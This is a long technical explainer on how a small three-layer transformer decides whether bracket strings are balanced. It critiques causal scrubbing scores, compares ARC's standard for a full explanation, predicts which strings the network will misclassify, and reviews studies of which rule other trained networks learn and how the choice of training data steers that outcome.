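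The comment suggested separating the two effects by multiplying the scrubbed network's log probability by one number and adding another, with both numbers chosen to give the lowest loss on the data. This makes the network less confident without giving it any new information about the string. The author expected the adjusted network to do much better than the constant guess, but didn't report trying it.

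A cruder adjustment uses only the accuracy. Suppose all the mistakes are on balanced strings, as nearly all of them seem to have been in experiment 3a. Out of 100 strings, 26 are balanced, and the network calls 18 of those unbalanced. Its 8 "balanced" answers are then all right, and 18 of its 92 "unbalanced" answers are wrong. Someone who knew these rates could replace every "unbalanced" answer with a 20% probability of being balanced, which would give an average loss of 0.45.

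Depending on how the mistakes are divided between balanced and unbalanced strings, the adjusted loss is between 0.30 and 0.47, which is 18% to 48% below the constant guess's loss of 0.573. The scrubbed network's answers therefore contain a modest amount of information that the constant guess lacks. The suggested adjustment might reduce the loss further, since it can also use differences in confidence between strings.

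Tao Lin, whom Chan and colleagues thank for writing the software they used, was not persuaded. Lin did not object in principle to evaluations in which a model does worse than a constant guess, but replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

Lin's criticism seems to have had an effect. A few months after the write-up, one of the researchers behind it commented under Redwood Research's main post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores, and thanked Lin for pressing the point. The comment describes the results for the bracket network and the small language model as "numbers like 20% and 50%", well below any published score for the brackets. It gives no calculation, but the 48% for experiment 1b in the table above suggests that the researcher had moved to a baseline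 like the constant guess.

The researcher would have been inclined to call an explanation "basically correct" if its scrubbing score was 95%. They preferred to call explanations with lower scores partially correct, but didn't know how valuable a partially correct explanation was. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that it uses. People would then try to raise the scrubbing score while searching for an explanation, and use the practical task to test whether the search had worked.

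Buck Shlegeris, one of the draft's eight authors, was more negative about the whole line of research in a later review of the main post. He still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one available. He thought the main contribution was a set of negative results about interpretability, and Redwood Research abandoned that work a few months later. He suspected that few others had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad, deservedly in his view.

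His pessimism was about networks larger than toy ones, for which he believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation. One commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy networks. The commenter had used it to check a published explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well. So a low score for the bracket explanation can't be due entirely to the severity of the test.

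### When more detail raised the score

Experiments 3c and 3d show that a score can also be too high. In experiment 3a, the whole vector that head 2.1 reads at a given position comes from one string. That vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs in the first two layers. In 3c, Chan and colleagues claimed that only three of these terms matter: the output of the first attention layer and the outputs of the two MLPs. They drew a separate string for each of the three, all with the same horizon result at that position, and took everything else from a fourth string chosen at random. In 3d they used two strings per position, one for the three terms together and a random one for the rest.

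The loss fell from 0.97 in 3a to 0.81 in 3d and 0.69 in 3c, so the loss recovered rose from 77% to 81% and 84%. The loss should have risen or stayed the same, because the extra detail permits more swaps.

The likely reason is that mixing terms from several strings removes stray signals. Suppose that, at each position, one string in fifty has a false sign of imbalance, spread equally over four terms, and that head 2.1 reacts only if all four are present. If each vector comes from a single string, the head reacts at one position in fifty, so over 40 positions the network misclassifies 55% of balanced strings. If the four terms come from four independent strings, all four strings must have the false sign, which happens at about one position in six million. The scrubbed network then classifies nearly every balanced string correctly, even though the explanation leaves out the stray signal.

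Chan and colleagues therefore rejected the gain. They argued that an explanation that permits drawing the terms separately also permits drawing them together, and they proposed an adversary who can choose between the permitted ways of sampling. In 3c or 3d, the adversary would draw all the terms at a position from the same string, which makes both experiments the same as 3a and returns the score to 77%.

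Adding detail can never raise the score against an adversary like this, because every harmful swap that was available before is still available. With random sampling, added detail can raise the score, so an increase can be an artefact. Experiment 3b also raised the score to 84%, but that increase reflects a real improvement because it came from correcting the definition of a failing position, which rules out some of the harmful swaps.

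### Wrong explanations that pass

For a trained network, nobody knows the true explanation, so it's hard to tell whether a score is misleading. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, avoided this problem by testing causal scrubbing on small calculations they had written themselves. One calculation added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 explanations, one for each possible ordering of the digits. The correct explanation had an error of zero. The more steps an explanation got wrong, the larger its error, up to a baseline of 68.2 for shuffled labels. In this case, causal scrubbing measured the quality of the explanations well.

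It failed on a calculation that added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2. The last number in the list was always 1 or −1, with equal probability. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false explanation that the calculation ignores this last number. Under that explanation, causal scrubbing can swap the last number for one from another list. Half the time the new number is the same as the old one, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistaken extra 2 and brings the error to zero. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average is

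½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2,

exactly the error of the original calculation. The false explanation scores 100%.

Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation and note that it is more likely when the original network performs poorly. The bracket network makes almost no mistakes on random strings. Its average loss is 0.0003, so swaps that happen to improve its answers can lower the average by at most that much. Cancellation therefore can't have hidden any noticeable part of the damage in Redwood's experiments.

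One proposed remedy for cancellation is to compare the scrubbed network's answers with the original network's, string by string, instead of with the correct labels. This would change little for the bracket network, because its original answers almost always match the labels. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Chan and colleagues did a coarser version of this by separating balanced from unbalanced strings, which is how they found that the scrubbed network rejected too many balanced ones.

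In the comments under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris returned to the idea of an adversary. Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps as an explanation permits, but an adversary would choose the permitted swaps that make the explanation look worst. One of the study's authors agreed that looking at the worst experiment would catch their false explanations. However, the worst case is probably a poorer measure of how wrong an explanation is, since one rare flaw could count as much as a fundamental one.

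The second pitfall is that causal scrubbing checks which feature a part of the network computes, but not how. For example, if an explanation treats a whole sorting program as one step, testing that step can't reveal which sorting method the program uses. Experiment 1b, which has the highest score (93%) but one of the least detailed explanations, has this limitation for everything upstream of the three heads. Its score would be the same if head 2.0 got the equal-count result from an entirely different calculation, as long as the head's output was unchanged.

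### What the account leaves out

A rough count of the weights helps show where the account lacks detail. In the student copy, the residual stream is 56 numbers wide. If the two heads in each layer split that width equally, as is usual, each head has four matrices of 56 by 28 numbers, or 6,272 weights. An MLP with 56 neurons has two matrices of 56 by 56 numbers, also 6,272 weights. The network's six heads and three MLPs therefore have 56,448 weights in total. The token vectors, layer norms, output map and constants bring the total to about 59,000.

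| Part | Job in the account | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0.0 | Writes the open proportion | A causal test of how its attention produces the proportion |
| Head 0.1 | None | – |
| Layer 0 and layer 1 MLPs | Turn proportions into test results | Which neurons do this, and how |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 | Copy the start-open-and-equal-count result to position 0 | Why head 2.0 also responds to some nesting errors |
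| Head 1.1 | None | Its suspected role in detecting nesting errors |
| Head 2.1 | Looks for a position that fails the horizon test | What it reads at each position |
| Layer 2 MLP | None | – |

Three of the nine parts, with a third of the weights, have no job in the account. This may not be a gap, because a trained network can contain parts that do nothing useful. The account includes the claim that these parts don't matter, and experiment 1b partly supports it. Chan and colleagues replaced what these parts write directly to position 0 with the parts' output on a random string, and the loss stayed fairly low. But heads 0.1 and 1.1 can also affect the verdict through later heads, and 1b leaves those paths intact.

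Head 1.1 probably has such an effect, through its suspected route to head 2.0. Chan and colleagues think that leaving out this route accounts for some of the increase in loss from 1b to 2a, but they didn't test an explanation that includes it, so how much it accounts for is unknown.

The MLPs are a larger gap in the account. Experiment 2a tests only the claim that head 0.0's output and the first bracket affect heads 1.0 and 2.0 by some path. Many of these paths pass through the MLPs, which the experiment runs unchanged, without any claim about what their neurons do. The peaks and steps described earlier show that an MLP could carry out both tests, but nobody has matched those peaks and steps to the 112 neurons in the first two layers. According to Chan and colleagues, causal scrubbing could test an explanation at the level of individual neurons.

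They recommended applying the methods of experiment 2 to the input of head 2.1 to improve their vague account of what the head reads. Experiments 3c and 3d were a step in that direction, but their scores can't be used as evidence because of the washing-out effect. The explanation also relies on the end marker carrying information about the last bracket, but does not identify which component puts it there.

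Chan and colleagues left some of the gaps deliberately. They assumed that head 0.0's attention is even on each side of the query because they preferred an account that people can understand. Estimating the attention position by position would probably match the network's behaviour better, but it would replace a simple idea with a large table of numbers.

The account also covers only the random strings. Chan and colleagues say the network's behaviour on the tricky strings may require a different explanation.

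### A stricter standard

None of these scores defines a complete explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of how to explain neural networks, has a more exact definition. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, trained on simple tasks. The bracket network has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and just one of its heads has more than four times as many.

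For ARC, explaining a network's performance means deducing it from the weights. Running the network on many inputs and averaging the results doesn't count as an explanation, however accurate the average. ARC then measures how surprising the deduction is, in bits. A yes-or-no check on the weights adds one bit if both outcomes were equally likely, and finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 adds 11. Any difference between the deduced and the actual performance also adds to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

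One of ARC's examples has ten parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of its weights took 14 bits, comparing coefficients took another 4, and two pairs of almost equal coefficients took about 22. From these 40 bits the researchers deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They judged that training could plausibly have supplied 40 bits of optimisation.

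The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it. ARC mentions work on bracket balancing as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks.

By this standard, the account of the bracket network is far from complete. Nobody has deduced from the weights how well the network carries out its two tests, although its accuracy of 99.99% is very close to the 100% that perfect tests would give. On long strings, for example, the MLPs may have to distinguish an open proportion of 0.5 from one of 0.513, and the account assumes that they can. It also gives no estimate of how often they fail, so it can't predict the one mistake in ten thousand. The causal scrubbing scores don't fill this gap, since each is an average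 over 2,000 sampled combinations of strings.

ARC's researchers ran into a similar difficulty with the 432-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. By extending this idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They still couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, or deduce the trained network's accuracy from what they had learned.

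## Which strings does the network get wrong, and does the mechanism explain why?

The network gets about one in ten thousand random strings wrong, but Chan and colleagues don't say which ones. They do say that it struggles with tricky strings that had fooled other models, even though these were in its training set. They give no accuracy figure or examples for the tricky strings. Several networks may share a weakness here, although the write-up doesn't describe the other models.

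Chan and colleagues left these strings out of the explanation mostly for convenience. They also argue that it is easier to explain something a network actually does, and this network does not get a low loss on the tricky strings.

The arena-in-12-weeks guide includes finding adversarial examples for the bracket network among its optional exercises, but doesn't report which strings the network misclassifies. It also links to an interactive page where anyone can look for failures by running ARENA's student copy on a string of their choice and viewing the attention, logits and prediction.

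Taken literally, Redwood's account implies that the network makes no mistakes. The equal-count test and the horizon test together classify every string correctly, and so do the versions that use the adjusted open proportion, p_adj. Any mistake must therefore come from something the account simplifies, such as head 0.0's slightly uneven attention or MLPs that can't quite separate two close values. The calculations below use the account's definitions to find the strings that leave the least room for such errors. The results are predictions that Chan and colleagues neither made nor tested.

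### How faint a nesting error can be

Take a string with equal totals and a position q that fails the horizon test. From q onward there are k more ( than ), so before q there must be k more ) than (. As in the definition of p_adj, suppose that head 0.0 gives every bracket from q onward the same attention, a_later, and every bracket before q the same attention, a_earlier. If each ( counts as +1 and each ) as −1, the weighted average is

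2p_adj − 1 = k·a_later − k·a_earlier,

and therefore

p_adj − 0.5 = (k/2)·(a_later − a_earlier).

This is the earlier formula for p_adj rewritten in terms of attention per bracket. The margin shrinks to zero as attention becomes uniform, and it is smallest when k is 1.

The hardest errors to detect are in strings of the form A)(B, where A and B are balanced blocks. The elevation is −1 at the middle ( and never negative elsewhere, so head 2.1 has only one failing position to detect. Suppose A has 30 brackets and B has 8. The failing position is 32, and five of the nine brackets from there onward are open, so the plain proportion is 5/9, or 0.556. If 70% of the attention goes to the 31 earlier brackets (b = 0.7), each of them gets 0.7/31 = 0.0226, and each of the last nine gets 0.3/9 = 0.0333. p_adj exceeds 0.5 by half the difference, about 0.005, so it is only 0.505.

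Nobody has published the actual value of b at this position. Chan and colleagues' condition, b < (q − 1)/n, requires only that b be below 0.775. The next table shows how the margin depends on where the error is and on how strongly head 0.0 favours later brackets. All the strings have 40 brackets and the form A)(B.

| Failing position | Margin if a later bracket gets 20 times the attention of an earlier one | 5 times | 1.5 times |
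|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 22 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 32 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 40 | 0.161 | 0.045 | 0.006 |

If the head strongly favours later brackets, errors are easy to detect near the end of the string and hard to detect near the start. If it favours them only slightly, errors are hard to detect everywhere. In the example with b = 0.7, each later bracket gets about 1.5 times the attention of an earlier one, which is close to the last column.

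A small margin can still lead to a confident mistake. The made-up step function from the earlier MLP illustration reaches 1 when 2p − 1 is 1/39, or 0.026. In the example, 2p_adj − 1 is 0.011, so the step reaches only 0.42. If head 2.1's attention score is proportional to this signal, the failing position scores 2.5 above the others instead of 6, and gets 23% of the attention instead of 91%. The vector the head takes from that position is also 42% as strong, so the push toward "unbalanced" is about a tenth of its full size.

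With the invented logits from the same illustration, the difference in favour of "balanced" would fall from 8 to about 6.4, and the network would give the wrong answer a probability of 99.8%. The real values are surely different, but if head 2.1 works as described, a weak signal impairs it in two ways.

### Most of these strings can't be failures

Strings of the form A)(B, where A and B are each balanced or empty, are exactly as common as balanced strings of the same length. Every nonempty balanced string can be written as (A)B, and moving its first bracket to just after that bracket's partner gives A)(B. We can reverse this move, so the two kinds match one to one. Among strings of 40 brackets with as many opening as closing brackets, one in 21 is balanced and another one in 21 has this form.

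This limits how often the network can misclassify strings of the form A)(B. Redwood raised the share of balanced strings in its random data but had no reason to raise the share of near misses. If all the strings had 40 brackets and came from fair coin flips before that adjustment, about one in 225 would have this form. Even if the network made all its mistakes on these strings, it would misclassify only about 2% of them. Shorter strings have this form more often, which lowers the limit.

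So the network correctly classifies nearly all strings with a single faint error. But we can infer very little about any particular string from this high accuracy. A random sequence of 40 brackets has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of being 15 opening brackets, 15 closing brackets, `)(`, 4 opening brackets and 4 closing brackets, in that order, so a test on 100,000 random strings will almost certainly not include it.

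### Why a tall block might be worse

In that string, each balanced block is as tall as possible, with all its opening brackets first. Under the assumption of even attention, p_adj at the failing position depends only on the totals, so the shapes of A and B don't affect it. They do if attention is uneven.

With even attention, the +1 and −1 of a matched pair of brackets in A cancel. If attention increases toward the query, the `)` gets slightly more weight than its `(` because it is further right, so the pair lowers the proportion. The effect grows with the distance between the two brackets. In a tall block of 30 brackets, the distances between partners are 1, 3, 5, …, 29, which add up to 225. In `()()()…`, the 15 distances add up to only 15.

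In the example with b = 0.7, suppose attention rises in equal steps from position 1 to position 31, just before the query. With a tall block, the margin disappears once position 31 gets about 6% more attention than position 1, but with `()()()…` in its place, position 31 would need about 63% more. So the network could reject one string and accept another with the same totals and the same error in the same place.

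This depends on head 0.0 being a poor separator. If b were 0.2, position 31 would need nearly nine times the attention of position 1 for a tall block to hide the error. Chan and colleagues describe the attention to earlier brackets as mostly flat, with various imperfections. That seems compatible with a 6% difference but not with a nearly ninefold one.

If attention instead decreased toward the query, each pair in A would push the proportion up, making the error easier to see. But the network could then mistake a balanced string for an unbalanced one. In a string with a tall block of 30 brackets followed by a balanced block of 10, the true proportion at position 31 is exactly 0.5, so a small push would lift it above the threshold. Tests for failures should therefore include balanced strings with tall blocks as well as unbalanced ones.

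If small margins cause the network's mistakes, it should make fewer of them as the dip gets deeper. When the middle of the string is `))((` instead of `)(`, k is 2 at the first of the two opening brackets, and the margin there is about twice as large for the same ratio of attention. If mistakes were just as common on deep dips, small margins would probably not be the cause.

### Errors at the start of a string

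The plain proportion has its smallest margin when the string begins with `)(` and contains equal numbers of `(` and `)`. In such a string of 40 brackets, p_2 is only about 0.013 above 0.5. Any attention to the first bracket shrinks this margin further, as the first row of the table shows.

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 don't need this margin, because they check the first bracket directly. The separate check probably helps because it covers the place where the horizon test is weakest, though this is an inference. About 27% of 40-bracket strings of the form A)(B have an empty first block, and the check alone rejects all of them. Another 27% have an empty second block and end in a (, which head 2.1 can detect from the end marker. The remaining 46% have their only error somewhere inside the string.

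Comparing strings that begin with `())(` to strings that begin with `)(` could test this inference. Strings that begin with `())(` and have no other error pass the first-bracket check, but their margin, about 0.014 at 40 brackets, is almost as small as the margin for `)(`. If that check protects the network at the start of a string, the network should get more of the `())(` strings wrong than the `)(` strings, even though the `())(` strings have a slightly larger margin.

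Long strings of odd length may be hard for a different reason. A balanced block of 38 brackets followed by a single ) passes the horizon test everywhere, so only heads 1.0 and 2.0 can reject it. The proportion of opening brackets at position 1 is 19/39, which differs from 0.5 by 0.013. In a string of 40 brackets with unequal numbers of each kind, the smallest possible difference is 0.025, about twice as much. The network trained on some strings of odd length, and it could have learned to reject them from the position of the end marker instead. Chan and colleagues don't report its accuracy on them.

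### Predicting failures from the exact attention

Chan and colleagues explain why head 2.1 misses the nesting error in strings like `))))(`, but the network as a whole still rejects those strings. They have not explained any mistake that the network makes. The evidence from causal scrubbing also concerns the signals that reach head 2.1 on average, and doesn't identify any string that the network gets wrong.

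They suggested estimating head 0.0's attention position by position, which they thought might help predict adversarial examples, but they did not try it.

The calculation looks manageable because, when the query is an opening bracket, a 40 by 40 table of scores covers every pair of brackets, with a few more scores for the start and end markers. These scores give the attention weights for a string of any length. The head's signal at any opening bracket is then the total weight on opening brackets minus the total weight on closing ones, apart from the small differences between value vectors.

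A search could use these weights to avoid trying trillions of strings. For fixed lengths of A and B, the signal at the only failing position is a sum with one term for each bracket. A program can build the two blocks one bracket at a time and, for each nesting depth, keep only the partial string with the lowest sum so far. This finds the string of that form for which head 0.0 signals the error most weakly. If the sum at the failing position is zero or negative, head 0.0 doesn't signal to the later layers that there are too many open brackets there.

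The network might still classify that string correctly, because the suspected route for nesting errors through heads 1.1 and 2.0 could detect what head 2.1 misses. A correct answer would therefore not refute the account of head 0.0. Nor would a wrong answer be enough to confirm it, since the MLPs could have caused the error.

Patching could distinguish these cases. On a string that the network wrongly accepts, we could strengthen head 0.0's signal at the failing position, for example by replacing its output there with its output from a string where the proportion is much higher. If the verdict changes to "unbalanced", the later layers can still use a clear signal, and a weak signal is a likely cause of the mistake. If the verdict stays "balanced", the fault is probably in the later layers. As a control, we could patch in the head's output from a string where the proportion is just as close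 to 0.5, which should not change the verdict.

Any list of failures found this way would apply to only one set of weights. The hundreds of transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) learned several different rules for unfamiliar inputs. A network that only compared the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, for example, would accept A)(B for any balanced strings A and B.

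## Do other networks trained on the task learn both tests?

Many networks don't learn both tests, at least when comparing the totals is enough to fit the training data. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, all of which classified at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly. Only three of them rejected all 1,000 strings in a further test, where the totals were equal but the nesting was wrong, as in `())(()`.

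### A training set that fits two rules

Li and colleagues deliberately left out of the training data strings like `())(()`, which have equal numbers of ( and ) but aren't balanced. Half of their 200,000 training strings were balanced, and the other half had unequal numbers of ( and ). Two rules therefore give the right answer on every training string. The nested rule accepts only balanced strings, so it requires both the equal-count test and the horizon test. The equal-count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of each bracket, so it doesn't need the horizon test.

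The left-out strings show which rule a network has learned, because the nested rule rejects them all and the equal-count rule accepts them all. Li and colleagues counted a rejection as correct, so a network scores 100% on these strings if it follows the nested rule perfectly and 0% if it follows the equal-count rule perfectly.

The results from the 270 networks show what training produces when the data doesn't distinguish between the rules. Redwood's training data did distinguish between them, because it included strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting. The results are therefore no reason to doubt that the 2022 network has a horizon test.

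The networks also differ from Redwood's in how they read a string.

| | The 2022 network | The 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Heads per layer | 2 | 2 or 4 |
| Where a position can attend | Anywhere except padding | Itself and earlier positions |
| Where the verdict comes out | At [BEGIN], on the left | At the end marker, on the right |
| Balanced share of the training strings | About 26% | 50% |
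| Equal totals with wrong nesting in training | Yes | No |

A model with a causal mask that classifies the string at the end marker would most naturally scan from left to right. In that direction, a nesting error is a position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. Scanning from either end tests the same nesting rule.

The 270 networks cover every combination of one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 and 0.01). Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to lower the loss. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the training strings. The networks have 53,000 to 153,000 parameters, and the smallest are about the size of Redwood's.

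### Three clusters, and many networks in between

Li and colleagues compared the networks by the probabilities each network gave to the left-out strings, and plotted networks with similar answers close together. One cluster was near the nested rule and another near the equal-count rule. A third, smaller cluster contained 18 networks that gave almost identical answers but followed neither rule. They accepted a left-out string if it began with a ( and rejected it if it began with a ).

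The number of layers made a large difference.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every left-out string | Judged left-out strings by the first bracket | Rejected at least 90% of left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The other 11 one-layer networks came close to the equal-count rule. Most of the deeper networks don't appear in any of the last three columns.

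Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the view that following a rule is all or nothing. The one-layer networks fit this view well, but the deeper ones less so. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, 28 rejected at least 90% of the left-out strings, about 20 rejected fewer than 10%, and the remaining 130 or so rejected between 10% and 90%.

Scores also fluctuated during training. Only 53% of the 270 networks settled on one side. Li and colleagues counted a network as settled if its score stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all of the remaining training.

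We can't infer what a network computes from an intermediate score. A network that rejects 60% of the left-out strings might have a horizon test that detects large nesting errors but misses small ones. Or it might instead use another property that often goes with bad nesting, such as which bracket comes first.

### Depth, weight decay and chance

None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nested rule, and Redwood's account of its own network suggests why. The equal-count test needs only one round of attention, but the horizon test needs two: one to give every position its own proportion and another to collect the results in one place. In a one-layer network, the end marker reads vectors that each contain only a bracket and its position, so there are no results to collect. This doesn't prove that a single layer couldn't apply the rule by some other method.

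The tendency towards the nested rule did not increase steadily with depth. It was strongest in two-layer networks, only about 2% of which rejected fewer than a fifth of the left-out strings. Three-layer networks varied far more, and their most common outcome was the equal-count rule.

The effect of weight decay also depended on depth. It moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule, but two-layer networks towards the nested rule. With two layers and the strongest weight decay, all 30 networks ended up on the nested side. People often say that weight decay favours simple solutions. If that is right, which rule is simpler must depend on the network, as Li and colleagues point out.

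The number of heads had no detectable effect on the score. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the training strings, often moved the score by ten percentage points or more. The largest change was over 90 points, nearly the full difference between the two rules' scores.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Every LSTM that learned the training task scored above 60% on the left-out strings, so none learned the equal-count rule. An LSTM can keep a running count by changing its memory at each bracket. This gives it the depth at every position before it reaches the final total, whereas a transformer can compute the final total in one step without working out the depth anywhere else. That may be why the LSTMs favoured nesting, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

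Networks could settle on the equal-count rule by the time they had fitted the training strings, but those that settled on the nested rule often took much longer. At the very start of training, the networks tended to reject left-out strings of all kinds, probably because the unbalanced training strings were much more varied than the balanced ones. A high score at that stage is therefore weak evidence that a network checks nesting.

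### The first-bracket shortcut

The 18 networks in the third cluster can't be relying on the first bracket alone, because they scored at least 99% and that shortcut would score only 75% on the training data. It classifies every balanced string correctly, since they all begin with `(`, but only about half of the unbalanced ones.

On the left-out strings, the shortcut scores about 55%, because about 55% of them begin with a ). Counting the strings confirms that figure. Among strings of length n that have equal totals and wrong nesting, the share that begin with a ) is

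(n + 2) / 2n,

which is 52.5% for 40 brackets and 54.5% for 22, close to the average length in this data.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a leftover circuit, which they call vestigial. Early in training, checking the first bracket is an easy way to do better than chance. The network later learns to compare the totals, which is enough for the training strings, but the old circuit remains. It makes no visible difference until the network gets a string with equal totals but wrong nesting.

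The effect of weight decay fits this hypothesis. All 18 networks were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the equal-count rule. Weight decay should gradually remove a circuit that has stopped being useful, and without weight decay, little would remove it.

The training histories of the other one-layer networks fit too. Many that ended with the equal-count rule scored near 55% partway through training. Li and colleagues had saved five checkpoints of each network, which let them examine its answers string by string. One-layer networks scoring between 54% and 56% almost always judged the left-out strings by the first bracket. Deeper networks sometimes passed through the same range, but they weren't using the first bracket at the saved checkpoints. All of this evidence comes from behaviour and training settings,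 and the study doesn't identify the leftover circuit in the weights.

Li and colleagues say the network suppresses the circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A simple sum would produce the same behaviour without suppression. Suppose the "balanced" logit starts 6 higher than the "unbalanced" one, and the difference falls by 12 if the totals are unequal and by another 12 if the first bracket is a ). Every training string then gets the right answer. The left-out strings always have equal totals, so only the first bracket can change the answer.

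This sum is the start-open-and-equal-count test, which heads 1.0 and 2.0 also carry out in the 2022 network. No balanced string begins with a ), so training doesn't penalize the check on the first bracket. On this reading, the 18 networks apply one rule to every string, but it looks like a different rule on each of the two sets. One rule or two would give the same answers, so only examining the weights could show which the networks use.

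### Choosing strings that favour one rule

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed which rule networks learned by changing the mix of training strings. They added only strings that both rules classify the same way, so the new data still didn't show which rule was right.

Their method depends on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights for a solution to work. Start from a trained network and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is less than ε above that of the trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of this region. The coefficient is the value that

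−log₂( V(ε/2) / V(ε) )

approaches as ε shrinks to zero. It is the number of bits of information needed to get from any setting within ε of the best loss to one within half that distance.

In a model with one weight, w, and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, so halving ε divides the width of this region by √2 and λ is ½. If we add a second weight that has no effect on the loss, λ stays at ½. If the second weight matters as much as the first, halving ε halves the area of the region and λ is 1. A lower λ therefore means that more weights, or combinations of weights, can vary with little effect on the loss.

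The coefficient becomes important when two solutions fit the data equally well, as the nested and equal-count solutions do. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to each region of possible weights after n training strings. For two solutions A and B with equal loss, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of A is approximately

(λ_B − λ_A) · ln n.

With 200,000 strings, A is about 200,000 times as probable as B if A's coefficient is lower by 1. To favour the nested rule, we would therefore look for data that raises the equal-count solution's coefficient relative to the nested solution's.

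Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet say it is a hypothesis that training tends to find the solutions the Bayesian calculation favours. This seems to be only a tendency, since among the 270 networks, those with the same data and settings often learned different rules.

To find suitable strings, Wang and Murfet estimated what they call susceptibilities. A string's susceptibility is the rate at which the coefficient changes as that string gets slightly more weight in the training data. To estimate it without retraining the network, they made many small random changes to the trained weights, keeping them close to the solution, and measured how the loss on the string varied along with the loss on the whole dataset.

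Each string has one susceptibility at a nested solution and another at an equal-count solution. If giving a string more weight would raise the coefficient more at one of these solutions, the string should push training towards the rule used by the other.

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training strings on 30 of the 270 networks, all with two or three layers. They then compared the three networks with the highest scores on the left-out strings, all about 91%, with the three that had the lowest, 11% or less. Two kinds of unbalanced string stood out:

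- "Almost nested" strings consist of a balanced string followed by two extra closing brackets, like `(())()))`. They had higher susceptibilities at the nested solutions.
- "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by exactly two, and a left-to-right balance that spends at least as much of the string below zero as above it, like `))(()())`. They had higher susceptibilities at the equal-count solutions.

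Both of these examples have three opening and five closing brackets, so both rules reject them.

The selection involved some judgment. The strings that most strongly favoured the nested rule were balanced, but Wang and Murfet could not see a clear pattern in them. They instead used the unbalanced strings, which were nearly as extreme, and wrote a procedure to generate more like them.

### What happened after retraining

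For each kind of string, Wang and Murfet made a modified training set by removing some of the original unbalanced strings and adding several copies of the new ones. They trained 100 networks on each modified set and another 100 on the original. They also measured the coefficients of 15 of the earlier three-layer networks on all three datasets to check whether the new data changed the coefficients as intended.

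| Training set | Intended change in the coefficient | Measured change | Mean score of the retrained networks on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Up at nested solutions | Up at nested solutions, almost none at equal-count ones | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | Up at equal-count solutions | Down everywhere, most of all at nested solutions | 0.497 |

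The almost nested strings worked as planned. They raised the coefficient where they were meant to, and all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule.

The almost equal strings made both solutions easier to maintain, especially the nested one. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings because they expected them to make the equal-count solution harder to maintain. The average score and the difference between the coefficients still moved in favour of the nested rule, but not by the expected mechanism.

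Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes very small ones. The changes were large. About 0.5% of random strings are almost nested, but in the modified set, the added almost nested strings made up 37% of the unbalanced strings. For almost equal strings, the share rose from about 4% to about 70%.

A simpler explanation may also account for both results, although nobody has tested it. In an almost nested string, the balance doesn't fall below zero until the last two brackets, so looking for nesting errors gives almost no help in rejecting it. In an almost equal string, the totals differ by only two, but the balance can be below zero for much of the string, so looking for nesting errors can give much stronger evidence than comparing the totals. If networks learn whichever test makes their training strings easiest to classify,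 the scores should move in the directions that Wang and Murfet found. Even if this explanation is right, the susceptibilities were still useful for picking out the strings.

The rise to 0.497 is also hard to interpret because of how the almost equal strings are generated. At every step from the left, the balance must have spent at least as many steps below zero as above it. Taken literally, this rule means that every added string begins with a ), because starting with a ( would break it at the first step. By my calculation, about 85% of the unbalanced strings in that training set would then begin with a ). Checking only the first bracket would correctly classify about 92% of the whole set, compared with 75% of the original set.

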